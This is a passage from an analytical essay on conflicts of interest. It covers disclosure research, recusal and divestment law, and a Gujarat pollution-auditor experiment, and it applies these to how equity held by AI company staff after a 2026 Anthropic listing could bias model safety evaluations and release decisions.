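Listeners may most need the option of consulting another adviser. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the coin experiment online, using photographs of jars and advice based on the averages from the original. Disclosure improved people's estimates when they could also consult an adviser with no conflict. It could also help when the conflicted adviser knew only a little more than they did, but it tended to do harm when that adviser knew much more. Participants were poor judges of whether they needed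 unbiased advice, so disclosing a conflict and leaving people to seek a second opinion may not be enough.

Disclosure is most useful when people know in advance that they will have to disclose a conflict and can still avoid it. It can also help when the listener has another source of advice or can punish an adviser who misleads them. It is most likely to do harm when the adviser can't avoid the conflict, knows far more than the listener and faces no consequences for exaggerating, especially if the listener has to answer face to face. In other cases, as with the hospital's letters, it may change very little.

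The engineer's position is closer to the harmful case. Her shares came with the job, and after three months of work on the product she knows much more about it than her managers do. Her managers may own shares too, which would give them a reason to be lenient, like the students Bruton and Sacco tested. The same problem arises when employees of an AI company disclose their shareholdings to one another. Her managers should still know about her shares, since otherwise they might trust her verdict too much. But the disclosure will protect the product's users only if someone acts on it, for instance by sending the test results to a reviewer who owns no shares.

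## Recusal, divestment and independent payment

Disclosure lets the engineer keep both her shares and her say over the product. A much older legal principle, *nemo iudex in sua causa* (Latin for "no one should be judge in their own cause"), would require her to give up one of them. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, finds it in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. The leading English case dates from 1610, when a college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison doctors who practised without a licence. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that this made the college both judge and party. The college apparently also kept part of the fines.

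James Madison gave the best-known reason for the principle in Federalist No. 10, an essay supporting the proposed American constitution. A man's interest in his own case, he wrote, "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison was mainly worried about legislative majorities voting themselves advantages, but his sentence also covers the two ways the engineer might fail. She might misread the evidence, which he thought certain, or misreport it, which he thought only likely. Moses makes the same distinction in a passage of Deuteronomy that Esenberg quotes in *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down*. He tells the judges of Israel that a gift "doth blind the eyes of the wise" and also twists the words of the righteous.

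If the engineer recused herself, she would have no say in the decision. Divestment would require her to give up her shares. With independent payment, someone other than the company under review chooses and pays the expert, which suits outside experts such as auditors.

### Rules for judges and officials

Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code requires federal judges to withdraw from a case whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality, and whenever they know that they, their spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in one of the parties, "however small". A judge who owned one share in a company with a billion shares would have to withdraw from a $100 million claim against it, even though the company's loss would make the judge only about ten cents poorer.

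A judge who owns shares in one of the parties can't hear the case, even if both sides agree. This rule, introduced by a 1974 bill, was stricter than the judges' own code of ethics, according to a White House file on the bill. The strictness makes sense because a lawyer might worry about offending a judge by refusing his request to stay on, much as patients and clients find it awkward to reject an adviser who has just disclosed a conflict of interest.

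A rule this simple can have odd results. *Ethics. To recuse or not?* describes the case of Judge Carl Barbier, who had lent money to Halliburton and Transocean by buying their debentures, a type of bond. An appeals court let him stay on the case because a lender does not own part of a company, but a single share in either would have disqualified him. A large loan to a shaky company could easily matter more to a judge than one share. Another clause partly deals with this by covering any interest that the outcome could substantially affect. Judges may also own shares through a mutual fund, as long as they don't help to manage it.

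In 1988 Congress allowed judges to sell shares and stay on a case if they had already spent substantial time on it before the shareholding came to light, provided the outcome could not have substantially affected the shares. This saves months of work, but selling the shares does not undo an opinion the judge formed while owning them. Chen and Gesche found signs that a commission can keep distorting advice after it has ended. The danger is much smaller if the judge did not know about the shares, because a stake can't influence someone who is unaware of it.

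Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts as taking part. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a business partner also count, as do those of a company with which the official is negotiating for a job. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the ban applies only if the matter will have a direct and predictable effect on the interest.

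Unlike judges, officials can obtain waivers if the person who appointed them decides, in writing and in advance, that the interest is too small to affect their work. The Code of Federal Regulations also exempts some holdings for all officials, on the ground that they are unlikely to affect what an official does. Congress may have been more flexible about officials because another judge can usually take over a case, whereas an agency may have only one person who understands a particular problem.

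### Why nobody has to prove bias

Neither law requires anyone to show that the money influenced a decision. The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, convicted Tumey of possessing alcohol, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid. The mayor received $12 for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Such fees brought him about $100 a month on top of his salary. The village also kept some of the fines. When a majority of its voters signed a petition against the arrangement, the mayor replied that he would keep the "liquor court" going if the village needed the money.

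The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice William Howard Taft accepted that some mayors would never let $12 affect their judgement, but he held that a trial is still unfair if the procedure offers a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to forget how much proof a conviction requires. The state had argued that such fees were traditional. Taft found that English justices of the peace had once received four shillings a day from a fund of fines, but they received it whether or not they convicted anyone.

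An institution's finances can tempt a decision-maker as well as his own. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to a mayor who took no share of the fines himself but was responsible for a village that relied on them. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), however, the Court saw no problem with a mayor who earned a fixed salary, had no executive duties and was only one of five members of the city's commission. An engineer with shares is like the mayor who tried Tumey. Paying her a fixed salary instead would bring her closer to the mayor in *Dugan*, unless she also ran a department whose budget depended on the product.

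The most disputed case of this kind is *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered a coal company to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, the company's head, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court. Benjamin refused to withdraw from the case and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that he should have withdrawn. The majority held that the risk of bias was too great, without finding that he was actually biased. Benjamin would keep his seat however he voted, so the main worry was gratitude, as it is with doctors who accept meals from drug companies. The dissenting justices objected that nobody could tell how much gratitude should require a judge to withdraw.

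When courts judge the position instead of the person, they don't have to investigate motives, and the rule covers sincere people as well as dishonest ones. Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* discusses a president who dismisses the person investigating him because he believes he is innocent. He might be deluding himself, and even if he is right, he cannot convince people who did not already believe him. Courts also need the public's confidence to function, and Nevels notes in *Bias and Interest* that judges must therefore appear impartial as well as be impartial.

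The rules also remove many people who would have judged well. The honest mayors Taft described lost their fees along with the others. Excluding such people seems acceptable where they are easy to replace, since a defendant can't know whether his mayor will be an honest one.

### How well people follow the rules

The rule about judges' shares is very clear, yet judges have often broken it. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. Some of the judges said the courts' screening software had missed conflicts because company names were misspelt. About two thirds of the rulings on contested motions in the 685 cases favoured the judge's financial interest. This doesn't show that the shares swayed anyone, because large companies may win just as often before judges who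 own no shares in them.

Congress responded in 2022 with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act, which requires courts to publish judges' financial reports in a searchable online database and judges to report share trades within 45 days. Lawyers can therefore check a judge's holdings, but they depend on the reports being accurate and complete. The law still allows judges to own shares in individual companies. Requiring them to hold only mutual funds would prevent most of these conflicts without relying on judges to remember to withdraw.

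Officials who break section 208 risk prison, but prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal prosecution statistics, lists two for the 2026 fiscal year. This may be because officials nearly always comply or because violations rarely come to light.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on independent payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures what the plant releases into the air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards, such as barring auditors from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and revoking their licences for false reports, but the results were widely distrusted. Plants paid an average of about 24,000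 rupees for an audit that should typically have cost around 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned the new rules to about half of the 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit. For those plants, they picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned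 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to check some of the plants still under the old system. The legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

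Under the new system, the figure fell to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when working under the new rules, so the improvement was not due to better auditors joining the scheme.

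Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's behaviour, since it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations.

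Duflo and colleagues changed all the parts at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If they had only raised the fee, auditors could have pocketed the extra money. If they had only added back-checks, auditors would still have wanted a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence that it helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random.

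The experiment is also much better evidence about lying than about sincere error. Auditors who misread ambiguous results out of loyalty would not produce a cluster of readings just below the limit, and an auditor who never took a measurement could not have misread it. Firms that reported honestly at one plant and falsely at another in the same season presumably knew which reports were false. An engineer who sincerely believes in her product might respond much less to the same reforms. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, even agents paid a flat fee privately leaned towards their clients. Random assignment may reduce this bias by giving auditors less time to form an attachment, but the Gujarat study did not measure anyone's beliefs.

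The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and a tentative estimate puts the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that it also fixed the fee in advance. The plants still pay this fee themselves. A company's money may therefore do little harm if the company can't choose the auditor, change the fee or dismiss anyone over a bad report. Whether the improvement lasts is less certain, since Duflo and colleagues followed the plants for only two years and warn that the people doing the back-checks could eventually collude with the auditors. (The working paper by Duflo and colleagues adds that at least one of them had disclosed a financial relationship of possible relevance.)

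### The case against strict separation

Vermeule thinks the maxim that no one should judge their own cause is a misleading half-truth. American legislators set their own salaries, and many government agencies bring charges and then rule on them. Sometimes no impartial judge exists. When federal judges sue over cuts to judicial pay, every judge who could hear the case has a stake in it. In other cases one would be too expensive. At local tennis tournaments, players in the early rounds call the balls on their own side of the net because the organisers can't afford a referee for every match.

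He mainly argues that impartiality competes with other goods, above all knowledge. Jurors in medieval England came from the neighbourhood and might already know the case, while modern courts exclude anyone who does. Agencies that regulate complicated industries often hire people with close ties to those industries, because few others understand them. Section 208 accepts this trade-off by letting advisory committee members stay if the official who appointed them certifies that the need for their services outweighs the conflict. The weakness of this arrangement is that the official has probably already decided she wants the expert's help.

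Knowing more about a case is a less convincing reason for letting people decide whether they are biased. When a lawyer asks a federal judge to withdraw, the judge usually rules on the request, and a higher court reviews the ruling only lightly. Defenders of this practice say a second judge would cause delay and know less about the case. But the request concerns the first judge's own impartiality, and people tend to underestimate their own bias, so a colleague who knew less about the lawsuit might well rule on the request better.

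Recusal also creates a much sharper conflict between impartiality and knowledge than divestment does. If the engineer withdraws, her managers lose the person who has spent three months studying the product, whereas if she sells her shares, they can still use what she knows. A shortage of qualified people is therefore a reason to let them decide without shares, provided that they can sell at a fair price and are willing to do so. If they would rather leave the company than sell, it loses as much knowledge as it would through recusal.

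Vermeule also suggests that rule-makers can let an interested person keep a power but make it harder to abuse. The framers of the American constitution gave each house of Congress the power to expel its own members because they did not want another branch to control that power. Madison feared that a majority would use it against its opponents, so he proposed requiring a two-thirds vote. A company could similarly let the engineer stop a release on her own, because her warnings deserve nearly full weight. Her approvals deserve less, so the company could require a second signature from someone without shares before accepting them.

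Vermeule concludes that rule-makers should add precautions only as long as the benefits of each new one outweigh its drawbacks. This advice is sensible but hard to apply. He concedes that rule-makers will usually have to guess, and he offers historical examples instead of measurements. In Gujarat, researchers did measure the benefits and cost of more independence, and the benefits appeared to be several times the cost.

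### Whether bearing losses improves judgement

Divestment is more open to the objection that it weakens motivation. Vermeule points out that people with a stake in a decision have the strongest reason to find out the facts. Selling the stake removes that reason. An engineer who could lose $600,000 may read every page of the test reports, while one on a fixed salary loses nothing by skimming them. Many investors want managers to own shares for this reason.

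The engineer's shares make her more careful than a bonus would, because she can lose money on them. Suppose the company paid her a $400,000 bonus for every release and took nothing back if users came to harm. If she cared only about money, she would approve any product. With her shares, she would gain $400,000 if no one was harmed and lose $600,000 if someone was, so she would approve a product only if the chance of harm was below 40%.

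But 40% is still far too high if the users would accept a risk of only 5%. In general, if she gains *G* from a safe release, loses *L* from a harmful one and gets nothing for holding the product back, she will approve whenever she thinks the chance of harm is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

To bring this down to 5%, she would have to lose $7.6 million from a harmful release, but she can lose at most the $600,000 her shares are worth, and users bear the rest of the harm. Giving her ten times as many shares would not help, because her possible gain and loss would both grow tenfold and the limit would stay at 40%.

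That calculation concerns what she would knowingly accept. The evidence that losses make people's beliefs more accurate is weaker still. The mortgage bankers risked their own money on houses and still misjudged the market. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, extra pay for accuracy helped only when it led people to gather better evidence. A stake may therefore make the engineer work harder without making her fairer, since she could spend the extra hours looking for faults in the one alarming test.

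A stake rewards accuracy only if the person holding it does better by being right whichever way the truth turns out. An insurer is in roughly this position. If it underestimates a risk, it has to pay too many claims, and if it overestimates the risk, a rival can offer a lower price and take the customer. Shares in the company that makes a product reward accuracy only when the product is safe. Their owner gains if the company releases a safe product and loses if it releases a dangerous one, but gets nothing for correctly stopping a dangerous release.

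An employer can also write a contract that rewards accuracy, whether the answer is reassuring or alarming. Suppose the engineer must state the probability that a product will cause serious harm. Her employer counts harm as 1 and no harm as 0, squares the gap between her figure and the outcome, and pays her $10,000 minus $10,000 times the squared gap. If she believes the chance is 20%, she can expect to earn $8,400 by saying so and $8,175 by saying 5%. Exaggerating the danger would also lower her expected pay. But the honest answer is worth only $225 more than the reassuring one, far less than a possible gain of $400,000 on her shares. The payment would probably have little effect unless she sold the shares first.

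Paying people for accuracy also requires someone to find out whether they were right. In Gujarat, an engineer from a college could measure the same chimney ten days later, but when a company holds a product back, nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. The company could instead pay the engineer who tested the product for agreeing with a second team that repeats her tests. That would reward accuracy only if the second team had no stake of its own and did not share her mistakes.

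## What people at AI companies have at stake and how it bears on safety judgements

The engineer's $600,000 in shares would be a small holding at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in its initial public offering (IPO). According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity. That is an average of about $44 million each, more than 70 times what the engineer has.

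It doesn't follow that their judgement is 70 times as distorted. With $44 million at stake and the value of ψ used earlier, Mayraz's formula would multiply the odds a person gives that a product is safe by more than a billion billion, and nobody reasons like that. Engelmann and colleagues found little sign that the bias grew with the amount at stake, though they tested only small sums. The size of these holdings is a good reason to look for bias at AI companies, but we can't tell much from it about how much bias to expect.

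### What Anthropic's staff own

Holdings vary widely around the average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and that about 600 early employees held more than $100 million. The estimates come from a model because the company has not published individual holdings.

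Much of this equity consists of stock options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price whatever the market price. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy at an average price of $2.91, as well as 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity. When a share sells for $83, an option to buy it for $2.91 is worth about $80, so its owner gains and loses almost as much as a shareholder. A new employee with an option to buy at $83 would have more reason to favour a gamble, because she would gain if the price rose but could leave the option unused if it fell.

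Employees at technology companies usually earn their equity gradually, often over four years, a process called vesting. Someone who resigns or loses her job normally forfeits whatever has not vested. An engineer who fears being fired for an unwelcome warning must therefore consider her salary and unvested shares, as well as the warning's effect on the share price.

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Further shares for the banks that arranged the sale, and a private sale to seven technology companies, brought the total to nearly $120 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The company was briefly worth $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.5 trillion five days later, when the price fell below $83. The later prices below are from *Anthropic ($ANT)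 Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) and *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| | One share | 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 | $8.30 million |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $11.15 million |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $9.72 million |
| 24 November, lowest price | $75.61 | $7.56 million |
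| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $8.19 million |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $9.19 million |

On 4 December alone, an Anthropic employee with 100,000 shares became about $900,000 richer. Most of the movements in the share price probably had little to do with whether Claude was safe. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) describes a wider sell-off of technology shares in the days after the listing. Anthropic's employees therefore have a stake in what investors think of AI in general. A plan for strict regulation could cost them money even if their company's models were harmless.

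Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. An employee with the average holding could have raised about $4.4 million before tax and kept about $39 million in stock. The seven founders together took nearly $2 billion from the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each sold more than $280 million. But each founder kept a stake worth more than $20 billion, so these sales cut what they could lose by less than 2%.

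The listing may also have changed how employees think of their shares. Before it, many hoped for a gain that might never come. Now they can check the value of their savings every day and see when it falls. In the experiments on wishful thinking, the evidence of bias was much stronger for feared losses than for hoped-for gains. But listed shares are also easier to sell, and employees who have sold theirs no longer have that reason to be biased.

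### Shares at other AI companies

OpenAI is still private. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed its plans, and it now expects to list in 2027. Until then, its staff can generally sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Employees waiting for the listing have an extra reason to hope that nothing alarming happens before it.

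Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which pays staff partly in Alphabet shares. Alphabet earns a great deal from search and advertising, so its share price depends much less on any one AI model than Anthropic's does. Suppose a long delay to a new model would lower Anthropic's share price by 10% and Alphabet's by 1%. An evaluator with $1 million in company shares would then lose $100,000 at Anthropic and $10,000 at Google DeepMind. Google also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, which gives DeepMind's staff a small indirect interest in a competitor.

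The AI company xAI is also part of a larger business, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June. Insiders usually have to wait after a listing before they can sell their shares. According to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, up to 797.6 million SpaceX shares were due to become available for sale on 8 December. Anyone who plans to sell on a date like this has a reason to want bad news to come after it.

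### Stakes without shares

An engineer who sold all their shares would still have an institutional stake. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore) reports that Anthropic advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers. Few other employers could match that, so losing the job would be expensive.

She would probably also lose standing. People at the leading AI companies work on systems that outsiders can't yet see, and researchers elsewhere want to know what they think. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told NPR that so much new wealth would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" at Anthropic. Friendship may matter as much. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents paid a flat fee favoured clients they had only just met. An evaluator may have worked for years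 with the people whose model she is judging, and a warning from her could ruin months of their work.

Belief in the company's mission is a less obvious stake. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites several former employees who said Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. An employee who shares that view may reason that if her company falls behind, a more reckless one will take its place. She may then see releasing a somewhat dangerous model as the safer choice if it keeps her company ahead.

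The argument could be right, and it may lead her to accept a danger she understands correctly. But Worsnip would call it suspiciously convenient, because following it also makes her shares more valuable. People at several AI companies can each believe that theirs is the responsible one, and most of them must be wrong. Someone may also find it easier to excuse a generous reading of a test if she thinks she is protecting humanity than if she knows her motive is financial.

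Some people outside the companies have a financial stake too. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and some of them intend to give away much of their wealth. Charities and research groups that work on AI safety could receive some of it. A group that expects a large gift has a reason to criticise Anthropic gently, or to criticise OpenAI more harshly, even if no donor has asked it to. Outsiders who rely on such groups for an independent opinion should therefore ask who funds them now and who might fund them later.

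### Where a stake could enter a safety decision

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff usually test whether it could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety policy. Managers then decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. A person with a stake could affect the outcome at each stage without falsifying a result.

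Nobody can test for everything, so someone has to choose which tests to run. In its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, Anthropic warned that it might fail to "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction". An evaluator who hopes for a release in March may honestly think that a test lasting until May would add little, even though a colleague with nothing to gain from the release might think it worth the wait.

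Test results also need checking, because a model can fail when the software around it breaks. Suppose a dangerous model fails a test 80% of the time. If the engineers run the test once, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If they investigate each failure, blame the software and rerun the test, but accept any pass without checking it, the chance rises to 36% if they allow one repeat and 59% if they allow three. Each repeat may have a plausible reason, but the engineers make an error by never checking whether a fault caused the pass. Kunda would expect people to treat a welcome result this way.

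Someone also has to decide what counts as passing a safety test. A policy might require stricter safeguards once a model gives a novice "substantial" help with a weapon. If novices with the model complete 30% of the steps and novices without it complete 20%, one evaluator may call that substantial and another may not, and neither has made a factual mistake. The people who write the policy can leave less room for judgement by choosing a number in advance, but they may own shares too, and they often know roughly how the current models perform.

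The last decision is whether to delay a release. Suppose that waiting three months would lower the share price by 5%, while releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. An employee who considered only the value of her shares would release now, and would do so at any chance of disaster below 5%. That threshold would be the same whether the disaster bankrupted the company or killed a million people, because her shares would be worthless either way.

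If a disaster would kill an employee too, her own life is a far better reason for caution than her shares are for haste. Her financial stake is therefore more worrying for dangers that would mostly hurt strangers, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Even when her own life is at risk, one employee seldom decides what a large company does, so a comforting belief that the work is safe adds little to the danger she faces. And if her colleagues are going ahead anyway, Bénabou's model suggests that she will find the truth harder to face.

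Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that investors would react if a safety decision hurt Anthropic's profits, and would have reasons to put pressure on the company. Anthropic also has about $70.7 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, due in the year after September 2026, and an unreleased model brings in no revenue. But the listing left the company with about $117 billion after fees, so it could afford to hold back a model for several months. On the day of the listing, Amodei similarly said that a stronger financial position would strengthen the company's resolve to do the right thing.

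The people with the most money at stake also have the most power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest chooses most of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Tallarita suggests they might do so in a dispute over whether to delay an advanced model a couple of months for extra tests.

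### A risk report that understated the pace of research

AI now does part of the work of building better AI. If this speeds up progress a lot, people have less time to find the faults in one model before the next arrives. Anthropic covered this danger in an August 2026 risk report. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in November and found that it understated how much Anthropic's research had accelerated.

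In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

It isn't clear that underestimating the acceleration served the financial interests of employees with shares. They might well prefer a report that makes the danger look smaller, but investors may be delighted to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its research, and Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan. On that reading, shareholders had a reason to exaggerate the acceleration. A simpler explanation for the error is that the pace was hard to measure and changing quickly, so careful people underestimated it.

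Anthropic also let METR see the data, which a company determined to hide the acceleration would not have done. But it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That reason may be sincere, though the redactions would also protect commercial secrets.

On 10 November, nine days before the listing, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations. This wording can usefully make a company act early, but it also leaves a great deal to judgement, because nobody can check in August whether an evaluator ought to expect a speed-up by the following spring.

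### Hiring, departures and the allocation of work

A company can act on its financial interests even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose 100 engineers work on safety, and half think the company's models are safe enough while half have doubts. Each year 10% of the confident engineers leave, and 30% of the doubters leave because they feel ignored. After three years about 36 confident engineers and 17 doubters remain, so the doubters have gone from half of the group to about a third, although nobody has changed their mind. If the company replaces those who left with people who admire its work, the doubters' share will fall further.

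Holman and Bruner found this kind of selection in research on heart drugs. In an AI company, it can happen without a plan to get rid of critics. Managers may give important reviews to people who finish on time, and a reviewer who keeps finding problems is often late. They may also tell only a small team about a danger, for good security reasons, so most employees never see the worrying results. People who fear AI may refuse to apply.

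Anthropic has tried to select for people who would put safety ahead of money. Fore repeats an Axios report that interviewers asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy. The question may discourage people who only want money, and it shows everyone else that the company at least wants to seem willing to make such a sacrifice.

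The question is a flawed test of character because candidates can guess which answer the interviewer hopes to hear. Some applicants reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Interviewers also can't use the question to identify people whose shares will distort their judgement, because most people don't expect to become biased. Amodei has reportedly worried that the company's enormous financial incentives will make it harder to keep employees who care about its mission. Several people who had worked at Anthropic or knew it well told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Rapid growth is enough to explain that, since thousands of newcomers bring habits from their old employers.

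OpenAI once gave departing employees a direct financial reason not to criticise it. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that those who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, refused to sign even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

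Many employers ask departing staff not to criticise them, so OpenAI's lawyers may have started with a standard form. The condition put pressure on what people said, but someone could sign and still think the company reckless. Outsiders could therefore learn very little from former employees' silence while the agreements were in force.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that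 talking to METR was his job.

If OpenAI's account is correct, money may have played no part, because companies dismiss people for mishandling confidential information on any subject. If the researchers are right, the managers may still have cared more about control or embarrassment than about the value of their shares. The public evidence can't settle which account is true, but the effect on the remaining employees doesn't depend on the motive. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who has read both accounts may decide that it is least risky to tell an outside evaluator as little as possible.

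### Warnings and resignations

Some people who own shares in the AI companies they work for also warn about those companies in public. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In September 2026 he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. His estimate suggests that large shareholdings don't always blind people to danger.

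He probably gave the warning because he believes it. Anthropic recruited many of its first employees from people who already feared advanced AI, and they would hardly be shocked to hear a colleague say so. His warning also concerns the next ten years, while he judged current models to be low-risk. Only a judgement about current models could stop a release this month and directly lower the share price. He may well be right about both, but a person can be frank about a distant catastrophe and still lean towards the answer he would prefer about a current model. His estimate is therefore better evidence that people who own shares can still worry about AI in general than that their decisions about releases are undistorted.

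The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus deserve less credit. The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were careless. But companies list dangers in a prospectus partly because investors may sue over risks they weren't told about, so a warning can serve the company's interests. Mowshowitz thinks the original filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He sees this as an attempt to sound like a normal company. That could reflect the habits of securities lawyers as much as a wish for a higher share price.

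Other employees have left, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. On the day Anthropic went public, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. People with unvested shares normally lose money by leaving a company two months before it goes public, so conviction explains such a resignation better than financial interest does.

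A resignation is still weak evidence about the people who stay. They may honestly disagree about the same facts, or think they can do more good from inside. Resigning also removes a doubter from the next safety review. Wealth can make leaving easier, since someone who has already sold $5 million of shares can resign without worrying about living expenses. Very large holdings may therefore make some people freer to speak while giving others more to protect.

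Outside critics need the same scrutiny. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has a professional interest in people thinking those benchmarks are needed. But he may have become worried first and founded the organisation as a result. He was also reporting other people's beliefs, and a reader would need to know their reasons before giving the remark much weight.

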